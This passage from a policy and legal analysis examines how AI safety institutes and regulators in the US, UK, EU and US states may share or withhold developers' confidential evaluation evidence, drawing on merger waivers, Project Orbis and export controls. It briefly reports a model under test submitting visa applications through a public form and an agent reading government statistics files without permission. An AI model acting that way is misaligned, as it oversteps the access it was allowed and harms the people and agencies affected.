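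Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets CAISI withhold from requesters trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained "from a person". The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer's unpublished report should qualify if CAISI gives that assurance. Courts have also treated foreign government agencies as persons, so CAISI could use the exemption for a file from UK AISI if its contents are commercial.

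CAISI's own test results have weaker protection. Because the government produced them rather than obtaining them from someone else, Exemption 4 covers only the parts that would reveal what the developer supplied. CAISI also lacks the exemption that Congress gave the FDA for information from foreign drug agencies. Classification may be the only dependable ground for refusing to release a transcript about a pathogen, since such a transcript has little to do with commerce.

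### Incident reports to the White House and the states

In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, responded by declaring that developers must disclose and repair such incidents. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

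No published rule covers who may see the reports. The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) notes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules and that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build the reporting system. In mid-November Michael was still describing progress on the standards for reports, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. Until the government adopts specific rules, the Trade Secrets Act and the ordinary freedom of information exemptions govern the reports, unless officials classify them.

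The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats with each other and with the government, and exempts what they share under it from freedom of information requests. Constantin reported that the Act would expire in December 2026. If it does, descriptions of an attack method that a developer sends to the US government after that will depend on Exemption 4 for protection from those requests.

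The new duty's value to foreign governments depends on whether American officials share what they learn. If OpenAI found another intrusion like the one at Services Australia, it should now report it to the US government. But no published rule requires American officials to tell the victim's government, and the Trade Secrets Act could stop them from passing on the report itself.

California has clearer terms in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. SB 53 exempts these incident reports and summaries, as well as whistleblowers'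 reports, from California's public records law.

California's emergency office or attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cyber security and national security. SB 53 does not list foreign authorities as recipients, so a foreign government that wanted a report would have to ask the federal government, where federal secrecy law would apply. California would never receive reports of many incidents, because SB 53 defines critical incidents narrowly. An agent that reads statistics files without permission, as happened in Australia, would probably not qualify.

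SB 53 also lets the emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting scheme in place of its own. If it accepted the White House's scheme, evidence would go to an office whose confidentiality rules are unpublished instead of one with a statutory public-records exemption.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Hochul and the legislature agreed to bring the Act closer to California's. The Act does not appear to name foreign authorities as recipients either.

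### UK AISI and the duty of confidence

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute sets out its functions, makes it a specific offence for its staff to reveal developers' secrets, or lists the foreign bodies with which it may share them. British ministers and their departments can generally do whatever the law does not forbid, so UK AISI does not need a statutory gateway to share information.

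UK AISI's main legal constraint is the common-law duty of confidence. Under the test in *Coco v A N Clark* (1969), a developer can sue if it shared confidential information in circumstances that implied a duty to keep it private, and the recipient then used or disclosed it without permission, harming the developer. The duty does not depend on a contract, so if OpenAI gives UK AISI an unreleased model's test results in confidence, UK AISI has a duty to protect them even though the company's memorandum of understanding with the British government is not binding.

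The terms on which a developer hands over evidence therefore largely determine where that evidence can go. If they forbid UK AISI to share results with partner institutes, or don't address sharing, UK AISI can share without permission only if it can show that the public interest justifies it. British courts have accepted this justification where the recipient was an authority that could act on a danger. In *W v Egdell* (1990), a psychiatrist sent a confidential report on a violent patient to the hospital and the Home Office because he thought the patient was still dangerous, and the Court of Appeal held that he was entitled to. UK AISI could make a similar argument for warning a foreign government about an imminent threat, but the argument would be much weaker for routine exchanges.

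The department must answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Three exemptions matter most:

- Section 27 covers confidential information from another state or an international organisation, which includes the EU. Officials must still weigh the public interest in releasing it.
- Section 41 covers information that the department obtained from somebody else, if its release would be a breach of confidence for which that person could sue. The Act requires no separate public interest test, although the public interest can be a defence to the breach itself.
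- Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm commercial interests, again subject to the public interest.

Section 41 protects information obtained from others, so it protects UK AISI's own test results less well than what developers and foreign authorities supply. To withhold its own results, UK AISI would have to rely on section 43 or on the exemptions for national security and for health and safety. American law has a similar gap, so an institute in either country may find it easier to withhold a foreign partner's test results than its own.

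Civil servants also commit a criminal offence under the Official Secrets Act 1989 if they make a damaging disclosure of confidential information from another state or an international organisation. UK AISI could cite this offence if a foreign authority asked what would happen to an official who leaked its evidence.

### How to judge "adequate" secrecy

The AI Act does not define an adequate level of confidentiality or appoint anyone to assess it. In data protection law, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that an "adequate" foreign regime must be essentially equivalent to the EU's own. If the Court read Article 78 of the AI Act the same way, the Commission would have to compare a foreign authority's secrecy rules with its own in some detail.

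Banking supervisors already make such comparisons. An international bank has several supervisors, who exchange confidential files and meet in groups called supervisory colleges. A supervisor from outside the EU can join an EU college only if all the EU authorities concerned consider its secrecy rules equivalent to theirs. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, assesses foreign regimes to help them decide, according to its *Guidelines on the equivalence of confidentiality and professional secrecy regimes* (2022). The assessments also help EU supervisors conclude bilateral agreements.

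The EBA's *Principles for the assessment of confidentiality and professional secrecy* (2022) sets out the criteria. The foreign law must make clear which information is confidential. The duty of secrecy must cover everyone who works or has worked for the authority, including outside auditors and experts. The authority may use the information only for specific purposes, such as supervising banks, and may disclose it only to certain bodies in circumstances that the law defines. The authority that originally supplied the information must expressly agree before it is disclosed to some recipients, including parliamentary inquiries. The EBA also looks for penalties for breaches and evidence that they have been successfully enforced.

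The EBA assesses one authority at a time, against particular EU laws. It assessed AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, only against the EU's money laundering rules, but the British Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) against four EU directives. It publishes its findings as guidelines, and national supervisors must tell it whether they will follow them and, if not, why. The Bank of Spain, for instance, adopted the EBA (2025) guidelines as its own on 27 April 2026.

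A finding that a foreign regulator's confidentiality regime is equivalent does not oblige anyone to share information. A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Updates Guidelines on Equivalence of Non-EU Confidentiality Regimes* (2020) reports that the EBA added New York's Department of Financial Services to its list of equivalent regimes in April 2020. The two bodies did not sign their memorandum of understanding on information exchange until October 2021, according to the EBA's *Bilateral cooperation and equivalence*.

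In December 2025 the EBA announced that it considered the confidentiality regimes of authorities in Australia, China, Montenegro, Peru, Serbia and the UK equivalent (EBA (2025)). The EBA's *Guidelines amending Guidelines on equivalence of confidentiality regimes* (2025) lists the provisions that meet each criterion for each authority, along with an overall result. The entry for China's banking regulator cites national laws on banking supervision and civil servants, and the regulator's internal rules on contractors and seconded staff. China's inclusion suggests that the EBA judges each authority's secrecy rules rather than whether governments trust each other. The list gives no reasons for finding each provision good enough and includes only authorities that passed, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the test is.

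The EBA's criteria do not cover cyber security. They would need to for AI, because a theft from a poorly protected server could do as much harm as a leak by a disloyal official. Article 78 already requires EU authorities to have adequate cyber security, so the Commission could reasonably ask the same of a foreign partner.

UK AISI would struggle to pass the banking test. The FCA's result rests on the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which defines confidential information and forbids its disclosure (section 348), allows listed exceptions (section 349) and makes breaches a crime (section 352). UK AISI could point to the duty of confidence and the Official Secrets Act, but no law limits the purposes for which it may use a developer's evidence or lists who may receive it. The EBA accepts contracts as a source of secrecy obligations, but the British entries cite a staff handbook and a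 code of conduct only alongside the statute. Parliament could fill the gap by passing a law for UK AISI that copies sections 348, 349 and 352.

CAISI could point to strong criminal penalties, but it has the same gap on permitted purposes and is not a regulator either. New York's Department of Financial Services is a regulator, and it will house the RAISE Act office. The EBA has already examined the department's secrecy rules, but its findings cover banking and would not extend to AI incident reports. The AI Office might find it easier to conclude an arrangement with the department than with CAISI.

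### Hypothetical: a biology test result between Brussels and London

Suppose testers find that an unreleased model can correct a novice's mistakes in growing a dangerous virus. Their evidence is a score, the test questions and 40 transcripts of the model's answers.

In one version, the AI Office has the evidence from its own evaluation, and UK AISI asks for it. Article 78 protects the transcripts, and the AI Office cannot share them under paragraph 5 without an arrangement. The Commission could negotiate one, but it would first have to decide whether UK AISI counts as a regulatory authority. It could instead make the arrangement with a British body that clearly does, such as the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates laboratory work with dangerous microbes. That body could pass the transcripts to UK AISI only if the arrangement allowed it. In the meantime, the AI Office could perhaps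 issue a general warning under paragraph 4, or ask the developer to send the evidence to UK AISI directly.

If the transcripts reached UK AISI, it could probably keep them secret. It could refuse a journalist's request for them under section 27, because they came from an international organisation in confidence, and probably also under the national security exemption. A tribunal would have little reason to find that publishing instructions for growing a virus was in the public interest.

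In the other version, UK AISI has run the test before release and the AI Office asks for the result. No British statute forbids the transfer. If the developer's access terms allowed sharing with partner governments, officials could send everything that day. If not, they would need the developer's permission or a public interest strong enough to justify a breach of confidence. UK AISI wrote the test questions itself, so it could send those without asking the developer.

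UK AISI has other reasons to hesitate. The AI Office could use the result as evidence for a fine, which would discourage the developer from giving UK AISI access again. If the Commission relied on the result, it might also have to show the test questions to the developer's outside lawyers and experts for its defence. The 2026 rules forbid those people to pass the questions on, but if the developer did get them, UK AISI could no longer rely on the test. The Commission's rules treat people who volunteer documents as having agreed to such access. It isn't clear whether that covers a foreign authority, so UK AISI would be wise to settle the point in writing before sending anything.

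### The rules side by side

| Holder of the evidence | May it send a developer's evidence abroad without consent? | Can it refuse to release what a foreign authority sends? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, to a foreign regulator with a confidentiality arrangement. None appears to exist, and AI institutes may not qualify. | Usually, if an exception in Regulation 1049/2001 applies. A developer facing a fine may get access. |
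| CAISI | Probably not. The Trade Secrets Act forbids it and no gateway appears to exist. | Yes for confidential commercial information. Other material may need classification. |
| White House task force | Probably not, for the same reason. It has published no rules of its own. | As for CAISI. |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 allows transfers only within the state and to the federal government. | SB 53's exemption covers reports from developers and whistleblowers. Foreign files would depend on general state law. |
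| New York's RAISE Act office (from January 2027) | The Act does not appear to provide for it. | Depends on state law. The EBA's finding covers only banking secrecy. |
| UK AISI | Yes, if the developer's terms allow it or a serious danger justifies it. No statute applies. | Usually, under sections 27 and 41 of the Freedom of Information Act. |

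## Developers' consent to passing evidence on

Secrecy law protects business information mostly for the benefit of its owner, so the owner can usually permit a transfer that the law would otherwise forbid. If Anthropic agreed in writing, CAISI could probably send one of the company's risk reports to the UK without breaching the Trade Secrets Act. UK AISI could likewise send test results to Australia without breaching its duty of confidence. The consent has to specify which evidence the authority may send, who may receive it and what they may do with it. It should also specify when the permission ends and whether the developer can withdraw it, though the standard forms in other fields omit both.

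### Merger waivers

Companies most routinely let regulators share their confidential information during mergers. A merger between multinationals often needs approval from competition agencies in several countries, and each agency collects its own confidential files on the companies' sales, prices and plans. The OECD notes that agencies generally disclose such files to foreign counterparts under a waiver from the company that submitted them, and more rarely through a legal gateway.

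The International Competition Network (ICN), to which most of the world's competition agencies belong, has published a standard waiver letter, along with a paper on why agencies want waivers and how to use them (ICN, 2005). The company addresses the letter to the agency that holds its files, waiving the confidentiality rules that stop the agency from disclosing them to one named foreign agency. The waiver covers only one proposed transaction. It applies to the documents, statements and data the company supplied in connection with that transaction, and to the agency's internal analyses that contain or refer to them. If it left out those analyses, officials would have to remove every sales figure from their memos before a call with colleagues abroad.

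A note to the form offers companies narrower versions that let the agencies discuss only the remedies each is considering, or only a specific issue such as which products compete with each other.

The US Department of Justice (DOJ) and Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both review mergers, have a more detailed form for civil cases, the *Model Waiver of Confidentiality*, last updated in 2015. A company that signs it keeps its protection against disclosure to anyone except the named foreign authority. The company accepts that this authority will protect the information "consistent with its laws", so it bears the risk that those laws are weak.

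The American form also covers company files that a foreign authority sends to the DOJ and FTC. The agencies treat these files as if they had requested them directly from the company, and can use them accordingly. If somebody requests the files under the Freedom of Information Act, the agencies will claim every exemption that applies, and will notify the company in writing if the requester sues. They also promise not to ask the foreign authority for material that is privileged under US law. Legal privilege protects a lawyer's advice to a client, and its rules differ between countries.

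The form has no expiry date and no procedure for withdrawal. Since it covers a single investigation, it permits little once the case closes. A company that changed its mind halfway could presumably write to stop further sharing, but foreign officials would still know what they had already read.

Suppose American and British officials are both reviewing a merger between two makers of hospital ventilators. ICN's *Merger Cooperation and Information Exchange* (2019) explains that even without a waiver from the companies, the officials may, depending on each agency's rules, discuss public information, the non-confidential parts of earlier cases, and matters that an agency normally keeps to itself but that no statute forbids it to disclose. The British officials could probably explain that they suspect the merger would raise the price of portable ventilators. They couldn't show the Americans the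 companies' sales data, so neither side could check whether their suspicions had the same basis.

Merging companies sign confidentiality waivers mainly because they want regulators to reach compatible decisions. If British regulators demand the sale of one factory and American regulators the sale of another, the merger may no longer be worth completing. Hogan Lovells (2018), a law firm, lists the recognised benefits of waivers: agencies can identify issues of common interest, improve their analysis and agree more effective remedies. Agencies also make signing easy. According to the CMA's *Confidentiality waiver template* (2020), the British merger authority typically seeks a waiver when other countries are investigating the same deal. The FTC designed its form for almost all civil matters so that lawyers would spend less time negotiating each waiver.

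Hogan Lovells reports that the American agencies tell companies that consent is entirely their choice and that a refusal "will not prejudice the outcome" of the investigation. The agencies add that refusing may have practical effects, such as a longer investigation or inconsistent decisions in different countries.

More companies now seem willing to accept the effects of refusing a waiver. In March 2026 Guillaume Loriot, a senior EU official, told a conference that he could see a trend of companies refusing waivers. He called it "shooting yourself in the foot", saying that refusal hurts the companies more than the regulators (Hirst, 2026). This is one official's impression, and he has an interest in persuading companies to sign. Figures on waivers are scarce. OECD and ICN's *Report on International Co-operation in Competition Enforcement* (2021) found that cooperation had increased in all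 areas of enforcement, but agencies can cooperate without waivers.

### Project Orbis

In merger control, agencies usually ask for consent after they have opened an investigation, but cancer drug companies can give it at the outset, as a condition of entering a joint review. The FDA started Project Orbis in May 2019 so that regulators in several countries could assess the same cancer drug at about the same time. Australia and Canada took part in the first review, and FDA's *Project Orbis* now lists them and six other partners: Brazil, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

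Either the company or the FDA's reviewers can propose a drug for Project Orbis. The FDA asks its partners which want to join, then tells the company, which sends an authorisation letter for each country involved. The regulators hold regular calls, and the FDA shares its analysis of the data. They also show each other their questions before sending them to the company, which reduces duplication. Each regulator makes its own decision on its own timetable. The FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions* encourages companies to apply to every interested partner but leaves the final choice to the companies.

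The letter follows a general template, FDA's *Model Owner's Authorization*, which companies can also use to release the manufacturing trade secrets that section 20.89 otherwise protects. The company names the drug application, the foreign agency and the purpose, and permits the FDA to share the information unredacted. It agrees to hold the FDA harmless for any injury that the sharing causes, so a company whose secrets leaked abroad would struggle to recover its losses from the agency. Like the merger form, the template has no expiry date. But an Orbis letter covers only one application, so the company must sign a new one each time it applies to sell the drug for another use.

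The template also has the company acknowledge that the information may fall under the Trade Secrets Act, so AI developers could adapt the letter for CAISI.

The Tan Sheet's *FDA May Seek Industry's Blanket Consent For Trade Secret Info Release* reports that an FDA official told a public meeting that the agency wanted alternatives to asking for consent case by case. Case-by-case consent would also burden AI institutes. If five foreign institutes each needed a consent letter for each of 40 evaluations, developers would have to sign 200 letters.

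Many companies have joined Orbis. In its first year they submitted 60 applications, and regulators granted 38 approvals, according to *Regulatory Reform Outcomes and Accelerated Regulatory Pathways for New Prescription Medicines*. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* reports that by early September 2024 the FDA had approved 101 cancer medicines through the project, and that at least one other country had approved 88 of them. Canada had approved 70 and Australia 64. About a third of Orbis approvals were for new drugs, and most of the rest extended existing drugs to new uses.

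The FDA's *OCE Regulatory Programs 2024* counted 23 Orbis approvals in 2024, and the FDA counted 19 in 2025. Sixteen of the 19 were for new uses, and the agency's cancer divisions approved 38 new uses in total that year. If the 38 include those 16, companies chose joint review for about two in five new uses. That is a high share for a voluntary scheme, especially since Orbis is meant for important drugs and some of the 38 may not have qualified.

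In *Project Orbis Participation in the Context of Evolving U.S. Drug Pricing Policies*, Ringger and Wissinger link the fall in 2025 to the US government's "most-favoured-nation" policy, which ties American drug prices to the lower prices that other rich countries pay. Under this policy, a company that launches early in a country with lower prices could earn less in the United States, so it has a reason to stay out of a project that speeds up foreign approvals. They work for Cencora, a drug distribution company, and warn that the 2025 data are immature. If they are right, the fall may have had nothing to do with secrecy, and companies withheld consent without any new reason to distrust the regulators.

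### Parallel scientific advice

Companies have shown far less interest in parallel scientific advice, which the FDA and the EMA have offered since 2005. A company that is still developing a drug emails both agencies its scientific questions, such as how to measure whether patients improve. If both accept, the company sends them the same briefing documents. The agencies meet without the company about five weeks after the EMA checks the documents, and all three meet about a month later. Each agency then gives its own written advice, which may differ from the other's.

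From 2017 to 2021 companies made 37 requests for parallel advice. The agencies accepted 26 and completed 22, because companies dropped the other four. They turned down most of the remaining requests because the drug was at too early a stage or because the product included a medical device, on which the EMA could not then advise. The yearly totals in Gravanis's *Updates from EMA on scientific advice* (2025) add up to nearly 3,600 advice procedures at the EMA over the same five years. Companies therefore rarely used the parallel route, and the 22 completed procedures equal about 0.6 percent of that total. Uptake was also low in a pilot for complex generic drugs, which only two companies completed in more than two years, according to Citeline's *FDA-EMA Pilot Advice Scheme On Complex Generics Sees Slow Uptake*.

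In December 2025 the EMA was preparing a survey on why so few companies apply for parallel advice. One likely reason is that companies gain less from it than from Orbis, which can bring a drug to market sooner in several countries. Parallel advice requires extra preparation for two opinions that may conflict. An AI developer that consents to sharing currently gets even less, because no country offers faster approval or fewer tests in return.

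### The agreements with CAISI and UK AISI

Five developers have testing agreements with CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, when CAISI was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to give the two companies feedback on safety "in close collaboration with its partners" at UK AISI. UK AISI could hardly have helped without seeing some of the findings, so both companies presumably accepted some sharing. Anthropic had already disclosed in June 2024 that UK AISI had shared its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American institute.

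Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated its two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from across the US government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

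These announcements are fairly clear about who may see the evidence inside the US government. Neither mentions sending it to a foreign institute, and the 2026 one doesn't mention UK AISI. That could mean the renegotiated agreements dropped the earlier cooperation, or only that the press office left it out. Because the announcements summarise the agreements rather than reproduce them, they don't show whether CAISI must ask the developer before each transfer, how long it keeps transcripts, or whether a developer that leaves the programme can demand its material back.

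The British government's memorandum with OpenAI covers what the company will give UK AISI, not what the institute may pass on to others. What UK AISI may share depends on each developer's terms, which could be quite different for the same kind of test.

### An illustrative consent clause

Suppose a developer has given UK AISI early access to a model, and the Australian and Japanese institutes want to know what UK AISI found. The clause below illustrates what the developer could sign. It does not come from any existing agreement.

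1. The Developer permits UK AISI to send the Recipients its evaluation report on the Model, the scores and settings, and any incident report that the Developer has submitted about the Model. UK AISI must get separate written permission before it sends transcripts. It may not send the Model or any means of access to it.
2. The Recipients are the AI safety institutes of Australia and Japan. Their contractors may see the evidence only after signing an equivalent promise of secrecy.
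3. The Recipients may use the evidence only to assess the Model's risks and advise their governments about them. They may not use it in proceedings against the Developer.
4. The Recipients will keep the evidence on encrypted systems in their own countries, restrict access to named staff and log everyone who opens it.
5. UK AISI will tell the Developer within five working days what it sent and to whom. A Recipient will tell both of them within 24 hours if it discovers a leak, or if anyone seeks the evidence through a court, a parliament or a freedom of information law.
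6. A Recipient may not pass the evidence to anyone else, including other parts of its own government, without the Developer's written permission. If the evidence reveals an imminent danger to life, the Recipient may warn whoever can prevent the harm, and will tell the Developer that it has done so.
7. This permission ends two years after the Model's public release. The Developer may end it earlier by giving 30 days' notice. When it ends, UK AISI will send nothing more, and the Recipients will delete the evidence but may keep their own conclusions.

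The third item would be the hardest to negotiate with a regulator. The DOJ and FTC accept no such limit when they receive merger files, and the EU AI Office could hardly promise to ignore evidence that a developer had broken the law. Institutes without power to fine anyone would give up little by making the promise. The ban on passing evidence within a government would be a problem for CAISI, whose evaluations draw on staff from other agencies, so an agreement with CAISI would have to list those agencies as recipients.

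The last item differs from the merger and drug forms because a model has no equivalent of a closed investigation. A transcript showing how to defeat a safeguard could stay dangerous for as long as the developer uses that safeguard. Because of the notice period, UK AISI would still have 30 days to send its report if a developer withdrew consent after a bad result.

The Australian and Japanese institutes would have to sign too, because a letter signed only by the developer would not bind them. Their signatures couldn't override their countries' freedom of information laws, so the clause gives the developer warning of a request but no right to block it. The developer can consent only for itself. If an incident report described the weakness in Services Australia's portal, OpenAI could release its own account of what the agent did, but UK AISI would need to ask the agency before telling anyone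 else how to get in.

### Whether developers should have a veto

If an authority can share evidence only with the developer's consent, the developer has a veto over who sees it. Supporters of a veto argue that without one, developers would hand over less. The argument is strongest for the most revealing evidence, because no law obliges developers to give CAISI models with the safeguards removed. A company that lost trust in CAISI could go back to offering the public version, whose refusals hide much of what the model can do. CAISI and every government that relied on it would then know less.

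The argument against a veto is that it lets developers pick their regulators. Orbis openly lets the company decide which partners receive its application. An AI developer could likewise let its results go to a purely advisory institute but not to the EU AI Office, which can fine it. It could also agree to share reassuring reports and hold back alarming ones. Countries with small markets would probably receive the least evidence.

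Merger control supports a veto less strongly than it seems to, because a company that refuses a waiver mostly causes delay. Each agency can still demand the documents under its own law. A drug company that stays out of Orbis must eventually apply to the Canadian regulator if it wants to sell the drug in Canada. Australia's AI institute has no comparable power, and a developer can serve Australian users over the internet without applying to anybody. If the developer refuses consent, the institute may never see the evidence.

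Developers cannot simply withhold evidence that the law requires them to submit. A developer that kept its model report from the AI Office for fear that it would be passed on would risk a fine. Drug companies have kept applying to the FDA even though, since 1993, it has been able to send their confidential commercial information abroad without permission. This is only limited evidence that companies will accept such sharing, because when the FDA extended its power to cover international organisations, it expected to ask for consent in almost all instances. Few companies may ever have had information shared against their will.

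Legal compulsion also covers only the evidence that the law lists. A resentful developer could file the required report and stop volunteering everything else, such as early versions of a model or an engineer's time to explain an odd result. This suggests different consent rules for required and voluntary evidence. A developer's veto over passing on legally required reports is hard to justify when the receiving authority protects secrets as well as the sending one. Consent is worth keeping for transcripts and special model versions that a developer supplies voluntarily, with an exception, like the one in US drug law, for serious and imminent danger.

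An authority could also treat silence as consent. It would tell the developer what it planned to send and to whom, and go ahead unless the developer objected with reasons within, say, ten days. The developer could still refuse, but refusing would take effort and leave a record. The authority might then tell its foreign counterpart about the refusal, and the counterpart could raise the matter with the developer. Merger officials similarly discuss cases without showing each other the files. Disclosing a refusal would not work for an unreleased model whose existence is secret.

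None of these rules guarantees that a developer chooses freely. The American merger agencies promise that refusing a waiver will not count against a company. A government that made early access to models a condition of training them on its territory, as the Australian parliamentary committee proposed, could hardly promise the same. Pressure can also come from the developer's own government, as when the White House asked American companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from UK AISI. Such pressure may lead a company to refuse a transfer it would otherwise have allowed.

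## Control by the developer's home government

A developer's own government may object to sharing safety evidence abroad, even if the developer consents and the foreign institute can keep the evidence confidential. Between June and October 2026, the US government repeatedly tried to control who could use new American models, once by legal order and otherwise by request. These interventions concerned access to models, but the government also has legal tools that cover test results and methods.

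### From the June order to the October reversal

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cyber security. It requires a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, to design classified tests of how well models can hack, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose with officials. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence.

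Ten days later the Commerce Department required one company, Anthropic, to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its new models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had raised concerns that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

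In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the weakness. It also mentioned that UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Under the letter's wording, those testers now needed an American licence to use the model.

Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction on 26 June, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

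On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then the companies had chosen their own early users, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reports that the White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. According to Quartz (2026), CNBC's story said a new programme named Gold Eagle held this power. But K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, separate from the review of new models, so CNBC's source may have confused the two programmes.

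In early August the leading developers agreed to a review framework at a White House meeting. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework or the list of trusted partners. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a foreign AI institute can be a trusted partner.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says the Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 that month after long negotiations, but not Mythos 5.1. At about the same time, OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the omission could have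 been one company's decision about one model.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that the report came two days after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also justified the request by saying "they're American companies", and called it "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The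 official's claim that this was already policy is consistent with the British test of GPT-6 Astra only if American agencies had finished testing that model first.

Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but it isn't clear that it did. Anthropic launched the model more than three weeks before Politico's story, and nobody has published the date of the request. However, the launch announcement mentioned "coordinating with the U.S. government" to bring in more domestic and international partners, which suggests Washington was already involved.

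The British government was restrained in public. After the Mythos 5.1 story, a Cabinet Office spokesperson stressed that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic, and said of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied privately. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House had not replied to Reuters when The Straits Times published the agency's account, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

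Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, 40 days passed between its launch and the reported reversal.

As reported, the September request covered only direct access to models. It did not stop CAISI from sending files to UK AISI, or a developer from sending its own risk report. UK AISI also kept its findings about earlier models. But the request took away UK AISI's early access without a change in law or a public objection from either company. A government that wants the first look at a model would probably also want a say over transcripts of CAISI's tests on it.

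### Export controls

American export controls cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them and decides which exports need a licence. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, and is called a "deemed export". Sharing such material with a British scientist on secondment to CAISI could therefore require a licence.

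The controls also apply after the information leaves the United States. UK AISI might need an American licence to pass controlled American technology on to Japan's institute. Neither the developer's consent nor a British promise to respect the developer's wishes about onward disclosure would remove any such requirement.

BIS can act quickly against one company by sending an "is informed" letter, which notifies the company that it needs a licence for a particular export, as it did with Anthropic in June. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the measure and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

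Commerce's power to send that letter is doubtful. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which implies that it lacks that power now, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users see only a model's replies, not its weights, architecture or source code. Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation. The essay counters that BIS does not treat finished software as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Commerce withdrew the letter a week after an Anthropic customer with employees in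 Canada sued on 23 June, so the courts may never settle the point.

Sending a copy of the weights is much closer to an ordinary export. A US rule from January 2025 would have specifically controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. There now seems to be no general licence requirement for sending weights to an ally such as Britain, though the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could impose one for a particular model by letter. Export rules on weights rarely affect institutes, which seldom hold the weights.

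Whether American export rules cover test results depends on what the results contain. A score or risk rating is hardly "technology", because it doesn't teach anyone how to make anything, but a transcript might qualify. According to the Harvard essay, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers could count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. This theory was a poor fit for the June letter, which targeted whole models. It fits a biology transcript better, because the testers were looking for such an answer. The rules exempt many exports to the agencies of allied governments, but the exemption leaves out some sensitive items, so CAISI's lawyers would have to check a pathogen transcript before sending it.

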